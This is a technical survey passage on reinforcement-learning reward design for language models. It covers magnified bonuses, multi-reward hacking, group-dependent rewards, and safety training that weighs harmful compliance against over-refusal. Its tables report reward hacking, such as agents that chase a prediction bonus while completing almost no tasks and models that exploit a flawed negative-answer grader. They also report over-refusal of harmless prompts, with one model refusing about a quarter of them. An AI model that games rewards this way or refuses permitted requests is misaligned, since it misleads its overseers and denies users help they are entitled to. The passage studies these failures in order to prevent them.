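### A small bonus when every attempt fails

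*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage a magnified bonus can do. Wang trained language model agents on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a bonus whenever its predictions of what it would see next became more accurate. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 per attempt.

When every attempt in a group fails, only the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions can make the attempts' rewards differ. In these groups, the advantages reached 5 to 9. Comparing eight rewards can produce an advantage of at most 2.65, but the software compared the rewards from every step of every attempt, up to 200 at once.

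The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model completed its tasks at the end of training.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 49.5% |
| Bonus | 1.0% |
| Bonus, leaving out groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Bonus, mean-centered advantages | 51.6% |
| No bonus, mean-centered advantages | 52.6% |

The collapsed agents predicted their next observation perfectly but completed no tasks. Wang compares this to the "dark room" puzzle of why a creature that avoids surprise doesn't stay in a dark room. Shrinking the bonus to a tenth of its size didn't help, and the success rate ended at 0% or 1% for all three sizes tested. Removing the division after a collapse didn't help either, presumably because the agent no longer had any successes to reinforce.

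A random bonus that the agent couldn't influence lowered success to 23.4% but didn't cause a collapse. Magnified noise therefore slows learning, but collapse also seems to require a bonus that the agent can pursue at the expense of the task. Most of these results come from one run each, but the gap between 1% and about 50% is far larger than the measurement error.

### Filters that read the combined score

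Dynamic sampling should remove groups in which every response fails, but it does so only if its filter checks the right score. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu gave a Qwen model 1 point for each correct answer and subtracted a length penalty of up to 0.3. Wrong answers of different lengths then have different combined scores, so a filter that removes only groups with identical combined scores keeps a group of wrong answers whose lengths differ.

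Yu compared three rules for leaving groups out of the update, using five responses per problem and 40 training steps. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about 71.5% of GSM8K, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved about 52% of a MATH sample. The table shows their accuracy after training.

| Groups left out | GSM8K, 1.5B, divided | GSM8K, 1.5B, mean-centered | MATH, 7B, divided | MATH, 7B, mean-centered |
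|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Identical combined scores | 4.0% | 74.7% | 0% | 63.9% |
| All right or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% | 64.7% | 66.5% |

Early in training, the filter on combined scores left out about two of the 32 groups in a batch, while the filter on correctness left out 16 to 24. The first column averages four runs per rule, and the others show single runs.

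These tests set the advantages of filtered groups to zero. Yu also used the DAPO trainer from verl, an open-source training library. This trainer replaces discarded groups with new ones. With the filter on combined scores, it never ran an extra round of sampling, and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0%. With the filter on correctness, it ran extra sampling in 29 of 40 steps, and accuracy rose to 76.3%. DAPO's published recipe filters on correctness, so the risk comes from changing that setting after adding a second reward.

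Some second rewards did not visibly reduce accuracy, including a penalty that favored long wrong answers and a reward that gave wrong answers a higher score for using the expected format. Yu suggests that a shortcut is most dangerous when it destroys the answer, as extreme brevity does. Rewarding a considerate tone is closer to the format case, because a response can be polite and still refuse the request. A bonus for giving the user something useful could be riskier, because a response can earn it by partly complying.

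For safety training, the equivalent filter would discard any group whose responses all got the same safety verdict. If every response complied, differences in tone couldn't reinforce any of those responses. But the filter would also discard groups in which every response refused, so the model could learn tone only from groups with mixed verdicts or from separate prompts.

### Why the easier reward wins

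Removing the division restores the developer's weights, but it can't correct weights that favor the wrong behavior. Suppose brevity and correctness each earn 1 point. A brief guess always earns the brevity reward and is right 10% of the time. A careful solution is right 91% of the time but brief only 10% of the time. The guess earns 1.10 points on average and the careful solution 1.01, so training favors guessing.

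Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a general version for a simplified model with two such behaviors. If both rewards have equal weight and the model can earn the second more reliably, training ends with the model guessing, the behavior that favors the second reward, even if it starts out mostly solving problems carefully. Guessing has the higher average reward in their model, so what they call "multi-reward hacking" doesn't require a fault in the training method.

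If brevity earns $w$ instead of 1, the same model favors the careful solution only if

$$\rho>w$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that a careful solution is right when it isn't brief. A bonus of 0.1 would therefore still favor guessing on problems with a $\rho$ below 10%. This condition assumes mean-centered advantages. With the division, hard problems are more exposed, because a group without a right answer gives the bonus a full-sized push at any weight.

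They tested two bonuses on mathematics problems. One rewarded responses under 200 tokens. The other rewarded any negative final answer, to imitate a flawed grader, although only about 5% of correct answers were negative. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Solved" means at least one of four attempts was right.

| Reward | Solved, brevity bonus | Average tokens | Solved, negative-answer bonus | Negative answers |
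|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 4% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Equal weights, mean-centered | 21.2% | 9 | 3.9% | 100% |
| Each reward normalized separately | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4% |
| Bonus only for right answers | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4% |

Mean-centering prevented the collapses that Wang and Yu studied but didn't help here, probably because the bonus was so large. Wang's bonus was at most a hundredth of the reward for success, and Yu's penalty was at most 0.3 of the reward for a right answer, while this bonus was worth as much as a right answer. Li and colleagues tested the smaller weight of 0.1 only with the division, so their results don't show whether a small bonus would be safe with mean-centered advantages.

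A weight that works for one model can also fail for another. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the negative-answer bonus had no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers almost every time.

### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding the rewards together. If one of two responses earns both rewards and the other earns neither, original GRPO gives them the same advantages as if the first had earned only one. GDPO gives them advantages twice as large as it would if the first had earned only one, before it rescales the whole batch. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also reweights rewards by how much they vary, so that each contributes equally.

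GDPO multiplies by the weights after the division, so the weights affect the advantages again. In the group of eight refusals, safety contributes nothing, and a tone weight of 0.02 gives advantages of ±0.02. But GDPO then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If every group in the batch ties on safety and splits evenly on tone, that standard deviation is also 0.02, and the tone advantages return to ±1. Normalizing each reward separately also magnifies tiny differences within a graded score, because it gives them the same spread as large ones.

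After training on mathematics with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 50.2% on AIME with GRPO and 53.1% with *GDPO*. Before training, it scored 55.4% but exceeded the token limit 86% of the time. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit under either method.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this change, the GDPO model reached 57.7% on AIME and exceeded the length limit 12.3% of the time. Li and colleagues found that a similar brevity rule shortened responses by 44% and preserved most of the accuracy.

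Other tests of separate normalization were less favorable. Wang found that it prevented the collapse on ALFWorld, but two runs ended at 31% and 42%, below comparable runs without the bonus. *What Broke & Why* reports four attempts at variants of GDPO, none of which beat the existing method. The first used five rewards, and the guide attributes its failure to a diluted correctness signal. It recommends giving secondary rewards only to correct responses.

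A conditional bonus also solves a problem that no choice of weights can. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed weighted sum obscures the differences between responses that earned different rewards. With equal weights, for instance, a true but curt answer scores the same as a false but warm one. If only true answers can earn the bonus for warmth, the false one scores 0.

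For the harmful request, a conditional tone bonus would go only to refusals. A group in which every response complies would produce no update, so politeness couldn't reinforce compliance. But in a group of eight refusals, all would qualify for the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation would still turn their differences in tone into a full-sized update. Preventing that also requires advantages that are mean-centered but not divided. Removing the division may interfere with learning, though, since the model in GDPO's tool-calling experiment never learned the required format without it.

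### Rewards that depend on the other responses

Unlike the rewards discussed so far, a diversity bonus depends on the content of the other responses in the group. A developer might use one to keep a model from giving every user the same opinion on a disputed question.

With groups of two, such a bonus has no effect. Suppose that the responses have quality scores $f_1$ and $f_2$, and each earns a bonus $b$ for differing from the other. The bonus is the same for both, so subtracting the group's mean removes it:

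$$A_1=(f_1+b)-\frac{f_1+f_2+2b}{2}=\frac{f_1-f_2}{2}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't bring it back. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove a general result for mean-centered advantages. On average, training favors responses that have a high value of

$$\text{own reward}+\alpha\times\text{total reward of the others},\qquad \alpha=-\frac{1}{G-1}$$

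For the update to increase the group's average reward, $\alpha$ would have to be +1. Because $\alpha$ is negative, a response gets credit for lowering the rewards of the others, which is why they call this a tournament. If a bonus depends equally on each pair of responses, the update gives the bonus only $(G-2)/(2(G-1))$ of its proper weight. That is zero for groups of two, a third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight.

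A developer can correct for this by multiplying the bonus by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight. No multiplier works for groups of two, and none generally works if the bonus also depends on the quality of the response. The paper's method, Team-GRPO, instead credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward.

Some of the abstention rewards described earlier also depend on the group. KARL rewards abstaining only if no response in the group is right, so a right answer lowers the rewards of any responses that abstained. With mean-centered advantages, this would lower the group mean and raise the right answer's advantage, encouraging answering a little more than one would expect from KARL's reward alone.

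Some rewards are meant to make the responses in a group compete. In Pref-GRPO, the win rates always add up to the same total, so no response can raise the group's average, and the win rates would provide no training signal for Team-GRPO.

### Matching the spread of human opinion

Gao and colleagues tested the theorem on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. Its reward was higher for answers that were common in that country and lower for answers that also appeared elsewhere in the group. Maximizing the group's average reward would make the model's answers match the country's distribution.

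The table gives the squared error between the model's answers and the survey's on new questions. Before training, the error was 0.197. The last column shows where mean-centered training would settle in a country split 60% to 40%, according to the paper's formula.

| Group size | Mean-centered | Team-GRPO | Predicted result for a 60–40 split, mean-centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.081 | 100–0 |
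| 4 | 0.181 | 0.074 | 80–20 |
| 8 | 0.179 | 0.077 | 73–27 |

With groups of two, the model nearly always gave the majority answer and ended much further from human opinion than before training. Larger groups helped, but even with an infinitely large group, the model would settle at a 70–30 split. Dividing by the standard deviation gave slightly larger errors, 0.508 for groups of two and 0.207 for groups of four.

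One experiment on open-ended prompts multiplied each response's quality score by a factor that grew with its distance from the other response in a group of two. Out of ten responses to a prompt, the untrained model gave an average of 4.3 distinct ones, compared with 2.7 after mean-centered training and 4.6 after Team-GRPO. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the mean-centered model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts. Increasing the weight on diversity in mean-centered training made responses more alike, because the factor amplified quality differences most in the pairs whose responses differed most.

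A developer who judged these models by single responses would miss the loss of diversity. The average quality of a single response rose from 7.6 to 9.0 with mean-centering, but only to 8.5 with Team-GRPO.

The reward in the survey task used the true distribution of answers, which is unavailable for most value questions. Without it, a diversity bonus can keep a model expressing several opinions but can't determine how common each should be. Even a model that matches the survey perfectly gives each user only one opinion, unless the reward also favors responses that present several.

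## Training models to refuse harmful requests

Safety training also uses several rewards, but developers usually apply them to different prompts. They reward safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on benign ones, as in DeepSeek-R1's training.

### The usual setup

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt. Some prompts asked for harmful information, some were ordinary instructions and some only sounded harmful. For each harmful prompt, a moderation model rated the answer from 0 to 1 on categories such as violence and harassment. The answer earned a reward of 1 if its highest rating was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that rating. On all other prompts, a general reward model scored helpfulness.

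The 0.1 cutoff has a useful side effect under original GRPO. All clearly safe answers score 1, so dividing by the standard deviation can't magnify tiny differences between their ratings.

Later recipes also reward responses to harmful and benign prompts differently. *SAVeR²* (2026) has the model run a safety check on benign prompts too and rewards it for concluding that it should answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores responses to benign prompts with a separate reward model that focuses on refusals.

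After training a model, researchers measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal. To measure harmful compliance, they give the model harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and use a judging model to count the harmful responses. To measure over-refusal, they count how many prompts the model refuses from XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

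### Why harmful prompts can't limit refusal

On a harmful prompt, a refusal earns the highest safety score available, so its advantage is never negative. Adding more harmful prompts to training therefore never penalizes refusal. The opposite holds for abstention under a correctness-only reward, where abstaining earns the lowest score and its advantage is never positive.

In early runs that used only harmful prompts, Kim and colleagues found that the reward quickly reached its maximum, responses became short and the model began refusing harmless requests. They also point out that a blank or unrelated answer can earn the full safety reward, so a good refusal can't score higher.

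Refusals spread to harmless prompts because the model uses the same parameters for harmful and harmless prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues studied this in supervised fine-tuning in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). Training a model to refuse one prompt raises its chance of refusing another roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts' gradients are. Toxic prompts and harmless ones that only sounded toxic had similar gradients throughout training. After training on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, the models refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts that sounded toxic.

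*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that, on prompts that models tend to over-refuse, gradients from harmful examples align more with refusing than with helping. GRPO also changes shared parameters through gradients, so it should cause the same spillover.

The limit on refusal therefore has to come from benign prompts, but a benign prompt discourages refusal only if at least one response in its group refuses. If the model refuses each benign prompt 0.4% of the time, only about 3% of groups of eight contain a refusal. At a 25% refusal rate, about 90% do. Benign prompts therefore discourage refusal weakly at first and more strongly as over-refusal spreads. If the model comes to refuse a benign prompt every time, that prompt's groups become degenerate and no longer discourage refusal.

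### When every response is unsafe

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3 models and to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using harmful prompts and a reward of 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones. In half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe.

If all prompts were equally hard, half of the groups would be entirely unsafe only if the model responded safely about 8% of the time. More likely, the model nearly always failed on some prompts and did much better on others.

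On the hardest prompts, the unsafe responses also became more varied during training, which Chen and colleagues call unsafe diversification. They attribute it to the entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. If every reachable response is unsafe and earns the same reward, only the KL anchor and this bonus still affect the update. Let β be the anchor's weight and η the bonus's weight. The training objective is then highest when each response's probability is proportional to

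$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the response's probability under the reference model. Since α is below 1, common responses lose probability to rare ones. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so α is 0.5. If the reference model gives one harmful answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the optimum is 75% and 25%. The model complies as often as before, but in more varied ways.

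Without an entropy bonus, α is 1 and the optimum is the reference model itself. DeepSeekMath's objective has no such bonus, so unsafe diversification isn't inherent to GRPO. The weights of 1 are also very large. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) used weights of 0.001 for both terms on most tokens in a similar safety experiment. Equal weights lead to the same optimum at any size, but small ones push toward it much more weakly relative to the advantages from other prompts.

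The theorem also assumes that the model can't reach a safe response. If it could, flattening might help. Suppose there were only one harmful answer and one refusal, and the reference model refused 0.01% of the time. With α at 0.5, the optimal refusal rate would be about 1%, so about 8% of groups of eight would contain a refusal. But real harmful answers can take far more forms than refusals, so much of the extra variety would probably still be harmful.

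### Plain GRPO can fail in either direction

The table shows Chen and colleagues' results before and after ordinary GRPO. The first three numeric columns give the share of harmful responses, and the last gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 32.6% | 8.3% → 32.0% | 43.0% → 34.5% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
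| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 27.7% | 4.5% → 2.2% | 38.4% → 30.1% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% → 31.9% | 63.6% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 36.5% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% → 18.8% | 54.0% → 7.7% | 49.7% → 12.4% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

Qwen3-4B became almost four times as likely to respond harmfully on StrongREJECT. This is only weak evidence that GRPO makes models less safe in general, because the same model improved on the other two harmfulness tests and the other three models improved on StrongREJECT.

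The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became much safer on all three tests but began refusing a quarter of the harmless prompts. Its average accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell from 67.7% to 63.3%.

Chen and colleagues' main safety score obscures this trade-off because it averages the three harmful-response rates with the over-refusal rate. The DeepSeek model's score improved from 39.1% to 16.1%. A model that refused every prompt would score 25%, which also looks like a large improvement over the untrained model.

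### Refusals written by the model itself

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) address the lack of sampled refusals by adding an instruction before each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. A guard model discards any responses that are still unsafe. They then fine-tune the original model to give the remaining responses without the instruction. For benign prompts, they train on the model's ordinary responses.

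Qwen3-4B complied with 38% of HarmBench requests without the instruction. When the instruction was added, the guard accepted more than 99% of the model's responses to harmful prompts, so the model could refuse but often didn't. After fine-tuning, its harmful responses on HarmBench fell to 9.6%, while over-refusal rose from 0.8% to 2.8%.

The instruction was essential. In a comparison without it, Lee and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and kept a prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B's average safety error, again including over-refusal, rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas the full method reduced it to 4.5%. If a model responds safely to a prompt 10% of the time, all five responses will be safe only once in 100,000 tries, so the training data contained almost none of the prompts on which the model most needed to improve.

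On a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, ThinkSafe reduced the average safety error from 48.2% to 29.7% in about three hours, while GRPO reduced it to 37.0% in 21 hours. GRPO did slightly better on reasoning, at 45.7% against 44.0%. GRPO's reward covered only safety and format, so it did not penalize refusing benign prompts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how GRPO would perform with a helpfulness reward.

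ThinkSafe depends on the model's earlier safety training. Lee and colleagues warn that a base model without any such training may not produce usable refusals even when told to refuse.

### Beacon

Chen and colleagues' own method, Beacon, keeps GRPO and adds four parts.

**Filtering.** Beacon pairs the response that has the highest advantage with the one that has the lowest, then the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Of the four pairs, it keeps the three with the largest gaps in advantage. When rewards take only two values, a group of two safe and six unsafe responses loses two unsafe ones. The remaining responses keep their original advantages.

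For every harmful prompt, Beacon also trains the model to reproduce a safe response and its reasoning from ThinkSafe's data. Unlike ANCHOR, Beacon keeps this reference outside the group and trains on it with a separate supervised term, which still provides a training signal when every sampled response is unsafe.

With **category-aware rewards**, the reward on harmful prompts is the safety score alone. On benign prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. Suppose a refusal of a benign request scores 1 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty. Its reward is the average, 0.6, while a good answer that scores 0.9 on all three earns 0.9. If only safety counted, the refusal would earn 1 and the good answer would still earn 0.9.

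An extra KL anchor on benign prompts leaves the model freer to change on harmful prompts. The anchor works well here because the original models refused at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. If a model already over-refused, the anchor would help preserve that behavior.

In the next table, each cell gives the average share of harmful responses on the three harmful tests, then the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

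| Model | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% / 0.8% | 5.8% / 2.8% | 1.9% / 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% / 2.0% | 5.6% / 1.2% | 2.1% / 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 30.8% / 6.4% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 21.5% / 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 13.0% / 25.6% | 24.9% / 1.6% | 8.2% / 0.4% |

Beacon had the lowest average harmful-response rate on all four models and kept over-refusal near its starting level. Human raters and a second judging model gave Qwen3-8B nearly the same scores, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. Beacon's weakest results were on HarmBench, where both DeepSeek models still gave harmful responses to more than 20% of requests.

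### Reference answers or a better group comparison

Beacon changes several things at once, so its overall results can't show which change matters. Chen and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B with different combinations of its four parts. "Safe in training" is the share of sampled responses to harmful prompts that were safe.

| Parts used | Safety error | Over-refusal | Safe in training |
|---|---|---|---|
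| Filtering only | 5.2% | 10.2% | 24% |
| Filtering and references | 2.4% | 14.4% | 50% |
| All except filtering | 5.4% | 1.4% | 50% |
| All except references | 4.7% | 1.6% | 50% |
| All except category-aware rewards | 2.0% | 7.8% | 50% |
| All except the benign anchor | 2.3% | 6.6% | 50% |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.2% | 51% |

References without protection for benign prompts increased over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%. Category-aware rewards and the benign anchor each roughly halved over-refusal, and together they nearly eliminated it.

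The error column is less reliable because its rows can't all use the same measure. The 1.9% for the full method is an average of four tests, one of which measures over-refusal. In the run with 14.4% over-refusal, that test alone would add 3.6 points to such an average, but the reported error is only 2.4%.

Taken at face value, the error rates suggest that filtering matters about as much as references. Without references, Beacon still reached 4.7%, compared with 15.5% for plain GRPO and 4.5% for ThinkSafe, which uses references alone. Chen and colleagues credit references with raising the share of safe training responses from 24% to 50%, but the run without references also reached 50%. The apparent importance of filtering is surprising because it drops only two of eight responses.

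Other changes to the group comparison didn't help. Chen and colleagues tested GDPO and two methods designed for groups with little or no difference in reward, and their average errors were between 16.1% and 16.5%, slightly worse than plain GRPO. Supervised training followed by GRPO had an average error of 12.5%, much higher than ThinkSafe's supervised training alone. On both DeepSeek models, plain GRPO produced fewer harmful responses than ThinkSafe, so using references isn't always more effective.

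In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse questions about particular people, such as Stephen King. They wanted the model to stop sharing certain knowledge, not to prevent harm, but the training problem is similar. They first fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals, then used GRPO to train it on both the forbidden questions and similar questions about permitted people, made, for instance, by replacing Stephen King with J.K. Rowling. During GRPO, they rewarded refusals on the forbidden questions and substantive answers on the permitted ones.

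The scores in the table measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones. Lower is better on forbidden questions, and higher is better on permitted ones.

| Training | Forbidden questions | Permitted questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Refusal examples only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| GRPO only | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| Instruction to forget during sampling, with GRPO | 44.2 | 65.5 |
| Refusal examples, then GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |
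| The same, with unrelated questions in place of near misses | 19.9 | 23.6 |

GRPO alone changed little, which is expected if the model almost never sampled a refusal. Refusal examples alone did somewhat better, and combining the two did far better than either. In this task, the examples introduced the behavior, and the group comparison then taught the model to use it consistently. An instruction during sampling only partly replaced the examples.

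### Teaching the boundary with benign prompts

The choice of benign prompts also matters. When unrelated questions replaced near misses, the model stopped answering most permitted questions (last row of that table). Near misses differ from forbidden questions only in the detail that should decide whether the model refuses, so a model that refuses both loses reward.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) applies the same idea to harmful requests. It extracts harmless phrases from the harmful training prompts and uses them to write benign prompts. Training a Llama 2 model with these prompts led to much less over-refusal than training it with generic instructions, and took fewer benign examples.

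Lu and colleagues' method, DCR, adds a step before ordinary supervised safety training. This step trains the model to represent toxic prompts differently from harmless prompts that sound toxic, in one of its middle layers. On OR-Bench, a set of such harmless prompts, the share that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered rose from 34% to 71%. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94%.

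Adding the same seemingly toxic prompts to the ordinary fine-tuning data raised the OR-Bench figure only to 53%, so the extra stage contributed more than the data alone. DCR also made the model's writing somewhat worse. A judging model preferred the DCR model's responses to those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 46% of the time. Since DCR comes before safety training, a developer could also use it before GRPO, but Lu and colleagues tested it only with supervised training.

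Kim and Kumar instead change how the model reasons about borderline requests. They argue that safety-trained models often refuse without considering whether the request has a harmless meaning. On harmful prompts, they therefore reward the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a limit, and for giving a safe final answer.

When these two rewards were added together, answers soon reached the highest safety score the reward could give, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to ordinary prompts and made the answers there less helpful. Kim and Kumar attribute this to safe answers being easier to learn. Standard-deviation normalization probably made the problem worse once the answers tied on safety, as with the tone bonus among eight refusals.

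The paper's final method, SEAR, gives each response two separately normalized advantages, one for the reasoning tokens and one for the answer tokens. It updates the model only on responses whose answer advantage isn't zero, so a group whose answers tie on safety can't reinforce harmful reasoning. SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 for a model trained only on answer safety.

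This improvement comes from changing the group comparison without adding reference refusals, although the starting model had already been trained on examples of safety reasoning. However, the combined score is a quadratic mean, which favors uneven results, so a model that resisted every attack by refusing every prompt would still score 0.71. SEAR also leaves harmful content in the reasoning, so developers would have to filter it before showing it to users.
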